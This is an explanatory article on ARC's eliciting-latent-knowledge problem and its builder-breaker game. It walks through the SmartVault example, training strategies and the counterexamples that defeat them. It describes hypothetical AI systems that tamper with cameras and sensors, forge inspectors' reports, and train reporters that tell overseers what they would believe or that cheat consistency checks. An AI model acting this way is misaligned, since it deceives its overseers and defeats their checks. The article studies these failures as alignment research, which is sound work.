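# Why every proposal lost in ARC's eliciting-latent-knowledge game, and what the losses show

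## What is the game, and how does each side win?

In AI alignment, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to answer truthfully about things it knows but its human overseers cannot observe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem and presented a series of possible solutions as a game between two players. A builder proposes a way of training the model, and a breaker describes a case in which that training fails. The breaker won every round in the report, and won again when outsiders sent in proposals in early 2022.

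The word "latent" refers to what the people questioning a model cannot observe. Gerlach's notice of a talk by Christiano, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, gives a simple example. A model that learns to predict the next frame of a video may work out the positions and velocities of objects because these help with the prediction, although it outputs only pictures. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) is more exact and treats a fact as latent if the people asking cannot observe it, whether or not the model can. In its example, a model reads weather reports that list temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and its developers ask whether the sun was shining. The model may have a good estimate, but nobody recorded the sunshine, so nobody can mark the answer right or wrong during training.

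The 2021 report came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded that year, according to the EA Forum's entry *Alignment Research Center*. Christiano had previously run the language model alignment team at OpenAI. ARC's job advertisement from that time, *ARC is hiring alignment theory researchers*, lists two research staff, Christiano and Mark Xu. The report's third author, Ajeya Cotra, worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Christiano is now ARC's executive director, and Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was giving him a seat on its board.

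### The SmartVault

Almost the whole discussion uses one imaginary example, the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has a camera, many other sensors, and actuators that can work together in complicated ways to stop even very skilled robbers. The owner can watch the room through the camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them.

The system's central part is the predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow if the SmartVault took those actions. People watch these predictions and rate how good the outcome looks, and another model learns to predict their ratings. A search procedure then looks through candidate sequences for one whose predicted footage should get a high rating. The owner doesn't need to understand the plan, because only the predicted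 outcome is rated.

The rating depends on the footage. A plan that keeps the diamond safe produces footage of a diamond on its pedestal, but so does a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or feeds the camera a false picture. If the actions are too complicated to follow, people cannot tell these plans apart, and their ratings don't steer the search away from the bad plans. Christiano described the same failure before the report, in *My research methodology* (2021). In his example, a planning system covertly gathers resources and spends them on faking what the cameras show. The faked scene can look much better than any future the system could really bring about.

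More cameras would help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent sensors but do not want to depend on them, because a sufficiently capable system might defeat them too. A human inspector who visits the vault and writes a report is also a kind of sensor, and in the worst case the system incapacitates the inspector and forges the report. They also dislike having people keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system they bought to guard it.

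Their alternative starts from the predictor. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a robber has hacked it, its internal computation must somehow take account of the hack. In that sense the predictor "knows" about the hack. If the owner could ask it whether the footage shows what is really in the room and get an honest answer, a "no" would be reason enough to reject the plan, even if the owner never understood how the trick worked.

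### One round of the game

A round has five steps. In the first, the builder proposes a training strategy. The report begins with the baseline, the strategy most people would try first. The builder adds an extra part to the predictor, called the reporter, which answers questions asked in ordinary language using the predictor's internal computation. People then train the reporter on questions they can answer with confidence. To collect such questions, they let a weak AI run the actuators, so that anyone who studies the video and the actions can see what happened. The weak AI may occasionally tamper with the camera, but only in obvious ways. The builder hopes that a reporter that answers correctly in these easy cases will also answer honestly in hard ones. This is reasonable because the predictor already has to work out what is going on, and putting the result into words may be the most natural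 way for the reporter to answer.

In the second step, the breaker replies with a test case, a hypothetical world in which the strategy might fail. Here the breaker supposes that the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets, and that their nets differ.

A Bayes net is a diagram of a probability model. Each node stands for a variable, which can be as broad as "Is the diamond in the room?" or as fine as the voltage on a wire. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Every node comes with a rule for the probability of its values given the values of its parents, the nodes whose arrows point to it. Multiplying these rules gives the probability of any complete state of the world:

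P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

It is easy to run a net forwards by sampling the top nodes, then the nodes below them, and so on. Inference, which means going from an observation back to its probable causes, can be extremely hard because there may be an enormous number of candidate explanations.

In the test case, the predictor fixes two of its nodes, the first part of the video (v₁) and the action sequence (a). It infers the probabilities of its hidden nodes (z) and uses them to forecast the second part of the video (v₂). If it forecasts a diamond on screen because a robber is going to hack the camera, the hack has to appear somewhere in z. The humans who label the training data have a net with different nodes (h). They see v₁, a and v₂, infer h, and use the relevant nodes to answer each question.

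In the third step, the builder says which reporter the strategy should produce in this world. This is the direct translator, which converts the predictor's knowledge into human concepts. It computes h = f(z), where f specifies how each human node depends on the predictor's nodes. For instance, the human net may have one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor's net has a node for every point in space that records what is there. The direct translator then only has to find the diamond among these points and check which human description fits its location. Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot say in general what f should be, or why such functions should exist. They think the game can start anyway, because it is easy to construct test cases in which the right translation is clear.

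In the fourth step the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. This is the human simulator. It takes only v₁, a and the forecast v₂ from the predictor, ignores the rest of z, and does inference in the human net, computing P(h | v₁, a, v₂) as a person would. It therefore answers with what a human would believe after seeing the same footage and actions. Suppose the question is whether the diamond is in the room:

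| What happens | Camera shows | Among the training cases? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | Yes | "It is there" | "It is there" |
| Theft in full view | Empty pedestal | Yes | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
| Theft with clumsy, obvious tampering | Suspicious picture of a diamond | Yes | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
| Theft with tampering that no human could detect | Diamond | No | "It is gone" | "It is there" |

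Training works by lowering the loss, a number that measures how far the reporter's answers are from the human labels. The two reporters give the same answer in every training case, so they have the same loss, and nothing in the data distinguishes them. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains in lay terms that the AI has no reason to prefer the truth to what the questioner thinks is true, or vice versa.

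The tie assumes that every label is correct, and the breaker beats the baseline even then. Labelling errors would favor the human simulator. People label the data by watching videos, and the human simulator imitates them, so it copies their mistakes and gets a lower loss than the direct translator, which gives the true answer. Christiano and colleagues mostly leave these errors aside. They see several plausible ways to reduce them, and they expect a strategy that reliably produced the direct translator from perfect data to tolerate some errors.

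The breaker also does not have to prove that training would produce the human simulator. Training uses gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters to lower the loss, and nobody knows which of the two reporters it would find. ARC rejects the strategy because the human simulator is a possible result. However, ARC does not count silly rivals, such as a reporter that answers correctly until 2022 and then says "banana". It expects that a realistic regulariser, a penalty in the training objective that favours some kinds of reporter over others, would rule those out.

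In the fifth step, the builder can contest the test case by asking for more detail, looking for an inconsistency, or arguing that the strategy would find the good reporter after all. An obvious objection is that no real neural network is one big Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues agree that a real model would be far messier, with rules of thumb, different methods for different situations, and algorithms nobody has thought of. They answer that the test case is logically consistent and physically possible, so a strategy must handle it, however unlikely it is. They add that a messy model would probably still do something like Bayes-net inference in places, and that mess is unlikely to make honesty easier to train. Mess might postpone the failure until models are larger. As a caricature, they imagine a method that works for clean nets of up to a billion parameters and for messy models of up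 to a trillion.

The rules of the game allow an appeal to mere possibility, and a builder accepts those rules by playing. The claim about messy models is a conjecture about neural networks. In 2021, ARC supported it with intuition and a few other simple test cases in which similar counterexamples worked. Someone who rejects the conjecture can accept that the breaker won the round and still doubt that we can learn much about real systems from the result.

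If the builder's defence succeeds, the breaker has to find a new test case. If it fails, the builder has to find a new strategy, though often the builder can first revise the desired reporter, perhaps borrowing an idea from the bad one. The builder has no defence left for the baseline, so the breaker wins the round. If the owner trained this reporter and got the human simulator, the SmartVault would be no safer than before. A plan that fools people watching the camera would also get a reassuring answer from the reporter, so the search would still reward tampering.

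Play is usually looser than this. The builder tends to offer a broad idea that could become many algorithms, and the breaker looks for one counterexample that defeats them all. If the breaker can't find one, the builder adds detail, which gives the breaker more to attack. Christiano and colleagues compare this vagueness to a mathematician leaving a proof informal because they could write out a formal version if asked.

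### What the breaker must show

A story is a counterexample only if the reporter's answer is clearly false, not just strange, and the model knows it is false. Christiano and colleagues split this requirement into three conditions.

1. The model understands the question. It is sufficient that it can predict how people would answer more or less any hypothetical question about what their words mean.
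2. Its answer is unambiguously wrong. Usually this means that the question concerns something concrete in the outside world, and that the situation is a central example of the concept involved.
3. It knows that the answer is wrong. The typical sign is a model that correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event and at the same time denies the event.

The swapped diamond meets all three conditions. A model that can predict human sentences about "diamond" and "still in the room" has what it needs to understand the question. The diamond has left the building, so the correct answer is no. The model predicts the footage correctly only because it accounts for the fake.

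The second condition excludes cases where people would dispute the answer. If a thief quickly replaces the diamond with a fake, everyone agrees that there has been a robbery. If someone replaces its carbon atoms one at a time over many years, people may argue about whether it is the same diamond, and ARC does not ask a reporter to settle the argument. ARC calls this restricted problem the "narrow" version of ELK, and elsewhere states the goal as honest answers to "straightforward" questions. The restriction does not apply to the method of the theft. Under *ARC's first technical report*, the forum post that announced the report, Cotra explained that the robber may use technology beyond human comprehension. The case still counts because people can understand that the diamond is gone.

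Charlie Steiner, one of the commenters there, was uneasy about this. He argued that what makes something "the same diamond" depends partly on how humans model the world. If one assumes that sameness is a property of the diamond alone, optimisation pressure may push a system towards the cases where that assumption fails. In the same discussion, ARC conceded that it had no precise definition of "no ambiguity", but it was comfortable using the notion to judge particular counterexamples because none so far had been close to borderline. That seems a fair reply for the diamond and the hacked camera, but it would be weaker if some future strategy failed only in disputed cases.

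The report doesn't formally define "knowledge" either, but its appendix gives tests that a good counterexample should pass. The predictor's computation should contain a feature that robustly tracks the fact in question, and this tracking should be part of why the predictions are accurate. In the SmartVault, the feature is whatever part of z represents the hack. Without it, the predictor would have predicted that the camera would show an empty pedestal. Christiano and colleagues say these tests are not necessary conditions for knowledge. If a story passed them all and the model still did not seem to know the fact, the builder could argue that it didn't, and people would judge whether the builder was right.

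### The limit on cost

A strategy can also lose by needing too much computation. ARC wants a competitive strategy, meaning one that needs only slightly more computation than training the same system without the safety measure. ARC calls the system without the measure the unaligned benchmark. Its formal statement of the problem defines the benchmark as an architecture, a loss and a procedure for minimising that loss. The builder must supply a modified architecture that does the same job and can also answer questions, plus a modified training procedure that needs a similar amount of computation. The finished model should run in about the same time as the benchmark and perform about as well when nobody asks it anything. When someone does ask a question, the model must not give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another.

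Without this limit, the builder could escape many counterexamples by using more resources, for instance on AI assistants that teach the human labellers everything the predictor has learned. The limit exists because somebody will probably build systems like the SmartVault if they turn out to be very effective, and a safe version at many times the cost would not remove the temptation to build the unsafe one. In *My research methodology*, Christiano rules out an algorithm if he can tell any story in which it ends up either uncompetitive or badly misaligned.

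### The worst case, and the two endings

ARC requires strategies to work in the worst case, however the trained model turns out to reason internally. Christiano and colleagues fear that a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another, and that the failure might be hard to study, or even notice, until the danger was close. Fast progress would make this worse. They therefore want a method that works however far developers scale their models and whatever the models learn. They also think the stricter standard could make the research easier, because finding one failure story is often simpler than explaining how an algorithm behaves in practice, toy cases become legitimate tests, and researchers can reject an idea on paper much faster than by experiment. *My research methodology* acknowledges that this standard is much harder to meet,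 and may be impossible.

ARC hoped the game would end in one of two ways. The builder would win with a strategy that appears to work on paper and that nobody can find a counterexample to, despite trying hard. Such a win would not prove the strategy safe. In *My research methodology*, Christiano expects at best convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure story, followed by a lot of practical work. The breaker would win with a test case that defeats every algorithm anyone can think of and undermines the intuition that ELK should be possible. Christiano counted that as a kind of victory too, since it would show what the fundamental difficulty is. He put the chance that there is a solution that works in the worst case at perhaps 50 per cent.

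To win the game, the breaker needs a single test case that defeats every strategy the builder could propose. Winning a series of rounds is not enough, because each counterexample eliminates only one strategy and others like it, and the builder can then propose something different.

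## How was each strategy in the report defeated?

The baseline lost because the human simulator and the direct translator gave the same answers on every training example. A builder can try to fix this by adding examples on which they differ, or by keeping the data and changing the training objective to favour the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues try three strategies that change the data and then five regularisers. To defeat each one, the breaker has to make a new assumption about the world or the model under which training still selects a bad reporter. ARC's wording suggests that some of these pessimistic assumptions are much shakier than others.

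### A human operator who labels their own tampering

The baseline's labels came from observers, so the builder first gets labels from someone who knows more. A trusted person operates the actuators, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the result. As a result, the training set includes cases in which the footage looks fine to an observer but is labeled as misleading.

Suppose the camera's software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around number 9. An observer happens to think of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was exploited, and concludes that nobody tampered with anything. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the label wrong. The direct translator gets it right as long as the predictor has detected the hack, so it now has the lower loss.

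The breaker replies with a more diligent simulator, a bad reporter that does the best inference it can in the human Bayes net, rather like an observer who patiently checks all hundred vulnerabilities. The operator found vulnerability 9 by thinking within the ordinary human model, and an observer who heard the plan explained would have followed it. Perfect inference would take far too much computation, but the reporter doesn't need it. If the predictor correctly forecasts normal footage after a hack, it must have identified the vulnerability, and the breaker supposes that a reporter doing its best would identify it too. If the predictor has missed the hack, the direct translator also answers wrongly, so it no longer scores better than the bad reporter on any training example.

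The two reporters give different answers once the SmartVault AI exploits something missing from the human net. In Christiano and colleagues' example, this is a fact about transistors that lets innocuous-looking operations corrupt the computer's memory. No amount of careful inference within the human net would reveal this fact, so the bad reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

ARC concedes in a footnote that this reporter is odd. A human operator could only have hit on the transistor attack by luck, and luck isn't really the most likely explanation of a plan that works so well. ARC still thinks a model could plausibly generalise this way, since nothing in training was so improbable. The most likely explanation might also be something worse, for example that somebody has assassinated the operator and a more intelligent AI is choosing the actions.

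### AI assistants that extend human understanding

If the human model lacks important facts, the builder can try to add them. People extend their models by reading, arguing and running experiments, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science". AI assistants could speed this up greatly. The operator would then use the new knowledge to invent and label examples of tampering that no human could have thought of before. A reporter that reasons in the original human net, however well, would get these examples wrong.

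The assistants must themselves be honest. Proposals for training such assistants include debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, and iterated amplification, in which a person works with copies of an AI to train a stronger one. Roughly, the hope is to train AI systems only on tasks that people can break into smaller and smaller pieces, until a person can check the smallest pieces directly. ARC lets the builder assume that some such method works. Christiano had looked for obstacles to debate and amplification, and he thought that the most severe ones remained even under this assumption.

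The breaker instead objects to the amount of computation required. Gradient descent built the predictor's net because that net explained the data, whereas science builds models through changes that people understand. There is no particular reason to expect the two processes to acquire the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. ARC gives the example of a more powerful future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does might take much more computation.

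If so, assistants that could teach people everything the predictor knows might need far more computation than the SmartVault AI, and the strategy would not be competitive. With limited computation, people end up with a better net than before but not as good as the predictor's. The bad reporter does its best inference in this improved net. As far as the people and their assistants can tell, it answers every training question correctly, but it misses any tampering that relies on knowledge they never acquired.

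This counterexample works only because of the limit on cost, and it depends on a guess about how efficiently gradient descent learns, which Christiano and colleagues call only "plausible". They say a builder could win the round by arguing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can learn, but they don't see how the argument would go. Whenever the builder asked whether people could discover some fact through a certain experiment, the breaker could answer "no", and the builder would have to find a contradiction in the answers.

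### Humans who adopt the best model that a search can find

If gradient descent is good at learning about the world, people might be able to use it to improve their own model of the world. Imitative generalisation is a speculative proposal for doing this. It trains a model to predict the forecasts that a person, helped by AI assistants, would make after adopting a given change to the human Bayes net. It then searches for the change that leads to the best forecasts, penalising changes that people find improbable. The search uses as much computation as training the unaligned benchmark would.

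A person then adopts the winning net and uses it to operate the SmartVault and label the videos. If all goes well, this net contains knowledge that science could not have reached on the same budget, so a reporter limited to the best scientific net gets some of the labels wrong.

The builder hopes that the search will add things such as the behaviour of transistors and leave familiar nodes such as "diamond" and "robber" alone. The breaker replies that, in the worst case, the best net has no such nodes. A person who used it would predict the footage very well but wouldn't know how to find a diamond in the net, and could label only the footage itself. A search that kept a node called "diamond" but changed its meaning would be just as bad, and worse if nobody noticed the change.

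Christiano and colleagues do not think this leaves the builder completely stuck. People might never have discovered this net by doing science, but now that they have it, they can watch how it makes its predictions. In the report's example, the aliens who simulate our universe give us the code, a computer that can run it, and the program that turns the simulation into video. Working out the rules unaided might have taken us tens of thousands of years. With the simulation running, we might match its parts to everyday objects in a few years, and the right match might be obvious once we saw it.

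But ARC wants a description of how people would recognise the right match for any net the breaker might give them, and it doesn't have one. A builder who simply trains a reporter to make the match may get a human simulator again, which is how the baseline failed.

### Ontology identification

The remaining problem is ontology identification, which means finding how the concepts in the model's picture of the world correspond to human concepts. In this special case of ELK, the predictor does nothing more complicated than inference in a probabilistic model, and the only difficulty is finding the correspondence. In other cases, the predictor might contain its own learning or planning processes. Christiano and colleagues set those cases aside in the main report and said they didn't know whether ontology identification was 50 per cent of the remaining difficulty or 5 per cent.

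The easiest mismatch to picture is one where people think in terms of solid objects and the AI models the world as atoms. ARC finds this useful for examples but doesn't think it very likely. An AI might instead make long-range predictions from sociological principles that people don't know, without representing what any individual believes. ARC worries most about a messier mismatch, in which the AI's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of ours and might not look like concepts to us at all. As evidence that this could happen, ARC cites large language models, whose internal workings include some structures that researchers can recognise and many that they can't.

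ARC credits researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with studying the problem long before it did. The earliest proposal that ARC knew of looks for a mapping between two models that makes them behave alike over time. Christiano and colleagues think it loses to a familiar counterexample. Suppose the vault is in state X, but someone has tampered with the sensors so that it looks to humans like state Y. The mapping that best reproduces the human model's behaviour sends X to Y, when it should send X to "a state in which the sensors show Y".

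### From data to regularisers

Richer data made the bad reporter's task harder each time, but the breaker could always describe a better-informed human simulator that fitted the new labels. Friedl and colleagues later proved a general result of this kind, that no feedback-based strategy depending only on a model's behaviour is certain to produce an honest one, even with perfect feedback. The remaining five strategies therefore also take account of the reporter's parameters and the computation it performs. Training minimises

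total loss = loss on the questions + λ × penalty

where the number λ sets how much the penalty counts. Both reporters answer the training questions equally well, so the penalty decides between them. This makes the breaker's task a little harder than in the baseline round, where a tie was enough. The breaker now has to describe a case in which the bad reporter gets the lower penalty.

### Penalising complexity

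The human simulator must contain a model of how people think, including all their concepts and the relationships among them. The direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's nodes. The translator therefore sounds simpler, so the builder penalises the reporter's complexity, measured for example by the sum of the squares of its parameters.

The builder can extend the idea by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as which places contain diamonds. A direct translator would need only a few definitions to answer that question, while a human simulator would still need the entire human model to answer it well.

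The breaker points out that the human simulator's complexity depends only on the size of the human net. The direct translator's complexity depends on the predictor's net as well, and can grow as that net grows. Here is an invented example. The human simulator always costs 100 units, and the direct translator costs 2 units for every thousand nodes in the predictor:

| Nodes in the predictor | Human simulator | Direct translator | Lower penalty |
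|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 20 | Direct translator |
| 50,000 | 100 | 100 | Tie |
| 200,000 | 100 | 400 | Human simulator |

For predictors with more than 50,000 nodes, the human simulator has a lower penalty than the direct translator. Raising λ does not help, because it scales both penalties by the same factor. Asking only one question raises the threshold but does not remove it. If it reduced the direct translator's penalty to 0.1 units per thousand nodes and left the human simulator's at 100, the threshold would be a million nodes. The strategy would still fail above that size, and a strategy that has to work in the worst case must work for predictors of any size.

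The pessimistic assumption is that translation keeps getting more complicated as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a reporter that has to count the people in a room, using a predictor that represents the room first as rigid objects, then as molecules, atoms, and finally fields. Each new layer puts more steps between the predictor's nodes and the idea of a person. They admit that this example isn't very realistic and that the process can't go on forever, because the physical world is only finitely complex. However, they think that other mismatches could have the same effect, and that the inner workings of existing deep learning models already look complicated enough to make the assumption plausible.

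An appendix makes the comparison more precise using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three rules. The predictor uses these rules to track individual cells. The humans see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they explain changes in the totals in terms of objects, such as a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally. The direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells for every object, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator stores only how the objects behave, and ARC assumes its size grows more slowly. The human simulator is therefore simpler if the objects are large enough.

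Against all four remaining regularisers, the breaker uses some form of this pattern, in which one penalty stays low while the other grows with the predictor.

### Penalising computation time

The human simulator has to do inference in the human net to answer even one question, whereas the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. The builder therefore penalises the time the reporter takes to answer.

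The breaker at first seems able to give the same reply as before. If the predictor's net has 10¹³ nodes, the direct translator may have to look at very many of them to answer almost any question, which could take a long time even if each look is quick. If the human simulator always took the same time, it would be faster than the direct translator once the predictor was large enough.

But after the operator strategy, the human simulator no longer uses a fixed amount of computation. It has to do the best inference it can, which takes more computation when the training examples are harder. The direct translator can reuse the inference the predictor has already done, and this advantage may increase as the predictor gets bigger. In the invented example, suppose harder training examples raised the human simulator's computation to 3 units per thousand nodes while the direct translator's stayed at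 2. Then the direct translator would use less computation at every size, and there would be no crossover for the breaker to use.

So the breaker has to assume that the inference problems in the training data are not too hard. Some inference problems are, since recovering a message from encrypted text can take a prohibitive amount of computation. But the human simulator only has to answer the training questions, and it isn't clear that any of them would be that hard. Encryption might not separate the reporters anyway, because the predictor probably couldn't read the message either, so the direct translator would have nothing to look up.

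For the builder to win, the training data would have to contain problems that are hard for the human simulator and easy for the direct translator. Direct translation would also have to be an efficient way to save time, because if some small change to the human simulator saved more, training would make that change instead. Christiano and colleagues could neither construct such a dataset nor rule one out. They write that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than all the earlier ones, and leave the question to further research.

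ARC would also accept a partial solution, in which direct translation is useful to the best-scoring reporter even if that reporter sometimes does something else. ARC thinks the hardest part of the problem is finding any training objective for which direct translation is part of the answer.

### Penalising dependence on late variables

The predictor computes its variables in some order, and the forecast of the second part of the video comes last. A reporter that depends on this forecast looks suspicious, because the direct translator should be able to use the nodes that represent the diamond itself, which the predictor computes earlier.

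The builder lets the reporter select which of the predictor's internal values to read and penalizes it for all the computation needed to produce them. The penalty also covers the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and repeat all the later work without penalty.

Suppose a robber puts a fake picture in front of the camera and steals the diamond, and the picture rips some time after he leaves. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has worked out that the robber takes the diamond. The human simulator can't answer until it has worked out whether a person watching the video will see the rip. The direct translator is therefore penalized less on examples like this one.

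The breaker's counterexample reverses the order of events. A very competent robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place, and makes sure that no clue will ever appear on screen. He will steal the diamond later, but only if he can do so undetected. When he tampers with the camera, it is already certain that nobody watching will believe the diamond is gone, even though it is still uncertain whether he will steal it.

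The bad reporter in this story follows the predictor's computation from the beginning and stops as soon as it finds either an argument that the diamond will be in the room or an argument that the human will believe it is. In the robber's case, it finds the argument about belief when it reaches the tampering, so it reports that the diamond is safe and never gets to the theft.

In most training cases, the diamond is there whenever a person would believe it is. Accepting either argument therefore doesn't reduce accuracy, and it sometimes lets the reporter answer sooner. A reporter that answered only with the truth would have to compute for longer, so it would receive a higher penalty.

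The breaker has to suppose that the shortcut helps on at least some training examples, and that the predictor is so large that working out each additional node takes a lot of computation. It can then be worthwhile to use a lot of computation looking for an argument that makes the extra nodes unnecessary. This is a less direct form of the earlier crossover, because looking for an argument need not take more computation as the predictor grows, while working out the extra nodes does.

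The builder still makes some progress in this round, because the bad reporter has to contain something like a direct translator. It searches for arguments that the diamond is really in the room as well as arguments about human belief. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, though less than 50 per cent likely, that better versions of these penalties would force a typical bad reporter to be able to translate directly. Someone might then be able to extract the translator and discard the shortcuts.

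### Penalising reporters that work with many predictors

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes have the same value, which would give nonsense if the predictor represented diamonds differently. The human simulator reads only the video and the actions, so it would give sensible-looking answers with almost any predictor that represented those in the same way. The builder therefore penalises reporters according to how many predictors they work with, where "work" means that the answers look plausible to a human who sees the predictions.

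This sounds arbitrary, but there is a reason for it. Someone who knows the human model and has a good dictionary between it and the predictor already knows a lot about the predictor. Describing the predictor and the direct translator together might therefore take fewer parameters than describing the predictor and the human simulator together. In practice, nobody can count all possible predictors, so ARC's algorithm searches for the simplest alternative that the reporter would work with. Leaving out some details, the penalty is

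size of the reporter + size of the predictor − size of the simplest predictor that works with this reporter

The breaker responds with a human simulator that stores a description of the predictor. Before answering a question, the simulator checks a random part of the predictor against this description. If they match, it simulates a human, and if they don't, it outputs nonsense. It therefore works with exactly one predictor, which is the best possible score on the count, and the check takes hardly any time. Its only disadvantage is the extra parameters needed to store the description.

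How much this matters depends on how long the description is. The invented example can be extended to show this. Take a predictor with 200,000 nodes, for which the direct translator costs 400 units and the human simulator 100. Suppose that the direct translator works only with the real predictor, and that the ordinary human simulator also works with a predictor of almost no size:

| Reporter | Penalty if the predictor takes 10 units to describe | Penalty if it takes 500 units |
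|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 400 + 10 − 10 = 400 | 400 + 500 − 500 = 400 |
| Human simulator | 100 + 10 − 0 = 110 | 100 + 500 − 0 = 600 |
| Human simulator with memorised predictor | 110 + 10 − 10 = 110 | 600 + 500 − 500 = 600 |

In these calculations the strategy succeeds against the complicated predictor and fails against the simple one. The breaker therefore needs a predictor that is easy to describe but has a huge number of nodes, so that translation is still hard. A model of low-level physics could fit this description, because it applies the same few laws to enormous numbers of atoms. There is still a point at which direct translation becomes harder than the bad reporter's method, but the difficulty of the bad reporter's method now depends on the length of the predictor's description, while the difficulty of direct translation depends on the number of nodes.

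Besides the laws of physics, a real predictor would need information about which arrangements of atoms are likely at the start, including the ones that make up people. This would require all of its information about human psychology, which makes a short description of the predictor much less likely. Christiano and colleagues reply that this part of the predictor gives neither reporter an advantage, since both reporters contain a full description of how humans answer questions and so help to compress it. Any difference would have to come from the rest of the predictor, which might still be simple. They doubt that the strategy can solve the problem, but say the question "isn't completely settled". They also see significant promise in the strategy when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which they think is the typical case.

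### Penalising inconsistency across inputs

The last strategy compares the reporter's answers across many situations, because a set of answers can look suspicious even when each one looks reasonable. Suppose two situations involve nearly identical actions and footage, but the tampering is obvious in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering in that one and denies it in the other may be reporting only what a human could detect.

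An appendix describes a subtler sign of tampering. A robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him, which it does in 1 per cent of cases. In another 1 per cent, it tampers with the camera so that the diamond looks safe. Some action plans repeatedly access a particular location in the computer's memory, which is a step towards corrupting the camera. For these plans, the predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49 per cent. The humans can see the memory access but don't know that it matters, so they still put the chance at 1 per cent.

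With these plans, the predictor forecasts that the diamond will look safe about half the time. The human simulator explains that forecast using the human net, where tampering and a successful defence are equally likely, so it gives each a probability of about 25 per cent. It almost never reports both together, because either one alone explains the footage. If the two were independent, both would happen in about 6 per cent of cases. The direct translator reports a 49 per cent chance of tampering and a 1 per cent chance of a successful defence, without this negative correlation. A penalty on unexplained negative correlations would therefore favour the direct translator.

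Consistency checks could make cheating require much more computation. If training compares randomly chosen situations, a bad reporter has to answer about each one without information about which others the humans will compare it with. Christiano and colleagues mention a similar result in the theory of computation. A weak examiner who questions two powerful witnesses separately can check many more claims than one who questions a single witness, because the two can't easily agree on a false story that will survive questions they haven't heard. Honesty might then be the policy that takes the least computation. ARC sees consistency checks as a possible way to supply the hard problems that the penalty on computation time lacked.

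The breaker replies that a bad reporter could learn to pass the checks. It might start with the human simulator's answers, look for suspicious correlations, and adjust the answers to cancel those correlations without changing what the answers imply about the footage. It would repeat this until few remained.

This defeats the strategy only if there is some way to cheat and it is easier than direct translation. ARC suspects that there is always a way to cheat. If there weren't, the checks alone would establish the truth, but people seem to need other preferences, such as a preference for simple theories, to choose between consistent stories.

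The argument about computation is the crossover again. Most of the cheating depends on the human model, so the computation it needs stays the same as the predictor grows. The exception is finding where the humans' expectations about the footage are wrong, which the bad reporter has to do because those errors determine which correlations look suspicious. The obvious way to find them is to run the whole predictor on several inputs, which takes more computation as the predictor grows.

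The breaker therefore also assumes that the bad reporter can find the errors using a model only a little better than the human one. If the human net has size N, this intermediate model might have size 2N and the predictor size 10¹² × N. The bad reporter could then run the intermediate model many times and still use far less computation than the direct translator.

This cheat might even look more consistent than the honest answers, because the human net contains real mistakes and the direct translator doesn't hide them. Christiano and colleagues say they have very little idea whether this would defeat strategies based on consistency. But they are no more confident in the breaker's general argument against consistency checks, which they call "very far from watertight", and they think it quite possible that some check would give the direct translator a large computational advantage.

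## What happened when outsiders played?

People outside ARC began proposing strategies before there was a prize. Most of these early ideas tried to expose tampering and did little to change how the reporter computes its answers. Christiano replied in the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, which restates proposals from David Dalrymple, Rohin Shah, Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell. He saw two hopes behind them, that other sensors or experiments might reveal a problem if the AI fooled one sensor, and that covert tampering might resemble visible tampering closely enough for people to recognise it.

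### More sensors, new experiments and resemblances

The simplest proposal is to hold some sensors back. The AI learns to predict what one set of cameras will show, and the owner installs a second set that it never has to predict. People look at both sets before they label the training data, so they sometimes notice tampering that the first set misses. The breaker replies that training may produce a better human simulator, which predicts the readings of all the sensors and answers as a person would after seeing them. This need not take much more computation. The AI might notice the extra sensors or work out from the owner's past actions where they are likely to be. Where it is unsure, it can predict what a sensor would show and imagine the human seeing that reading.

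A more ambitious version relies on predicted readings from sensors that nobody has built. The owner installs randomly chosen sensors and trains a model to predict each sensor's reading from its description. People could then ask for readings from many hypothetical sensors before deciding what happened. But every description in the training data belongs to a real sensor. If the model can tell that a described sensor does not exist, it may treat the description only as a sign that somebody typed something odd into the dataset, and its prediction would be useless for checking the vault.

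Some tampering might also defeat any sensor. Christiano imagines an army of tiny machines that take apart the objects in the room and replace them with fakes. If somebody broke a fake egg, the machines could imitate the sound of the shell and make a yolk. In his more realistic case, the AI looks for sensors and tampers with every one it finds. It would have tampered with the hypothetical sensor too, so a false reading may be the correct answer about what that sensor would have shown.

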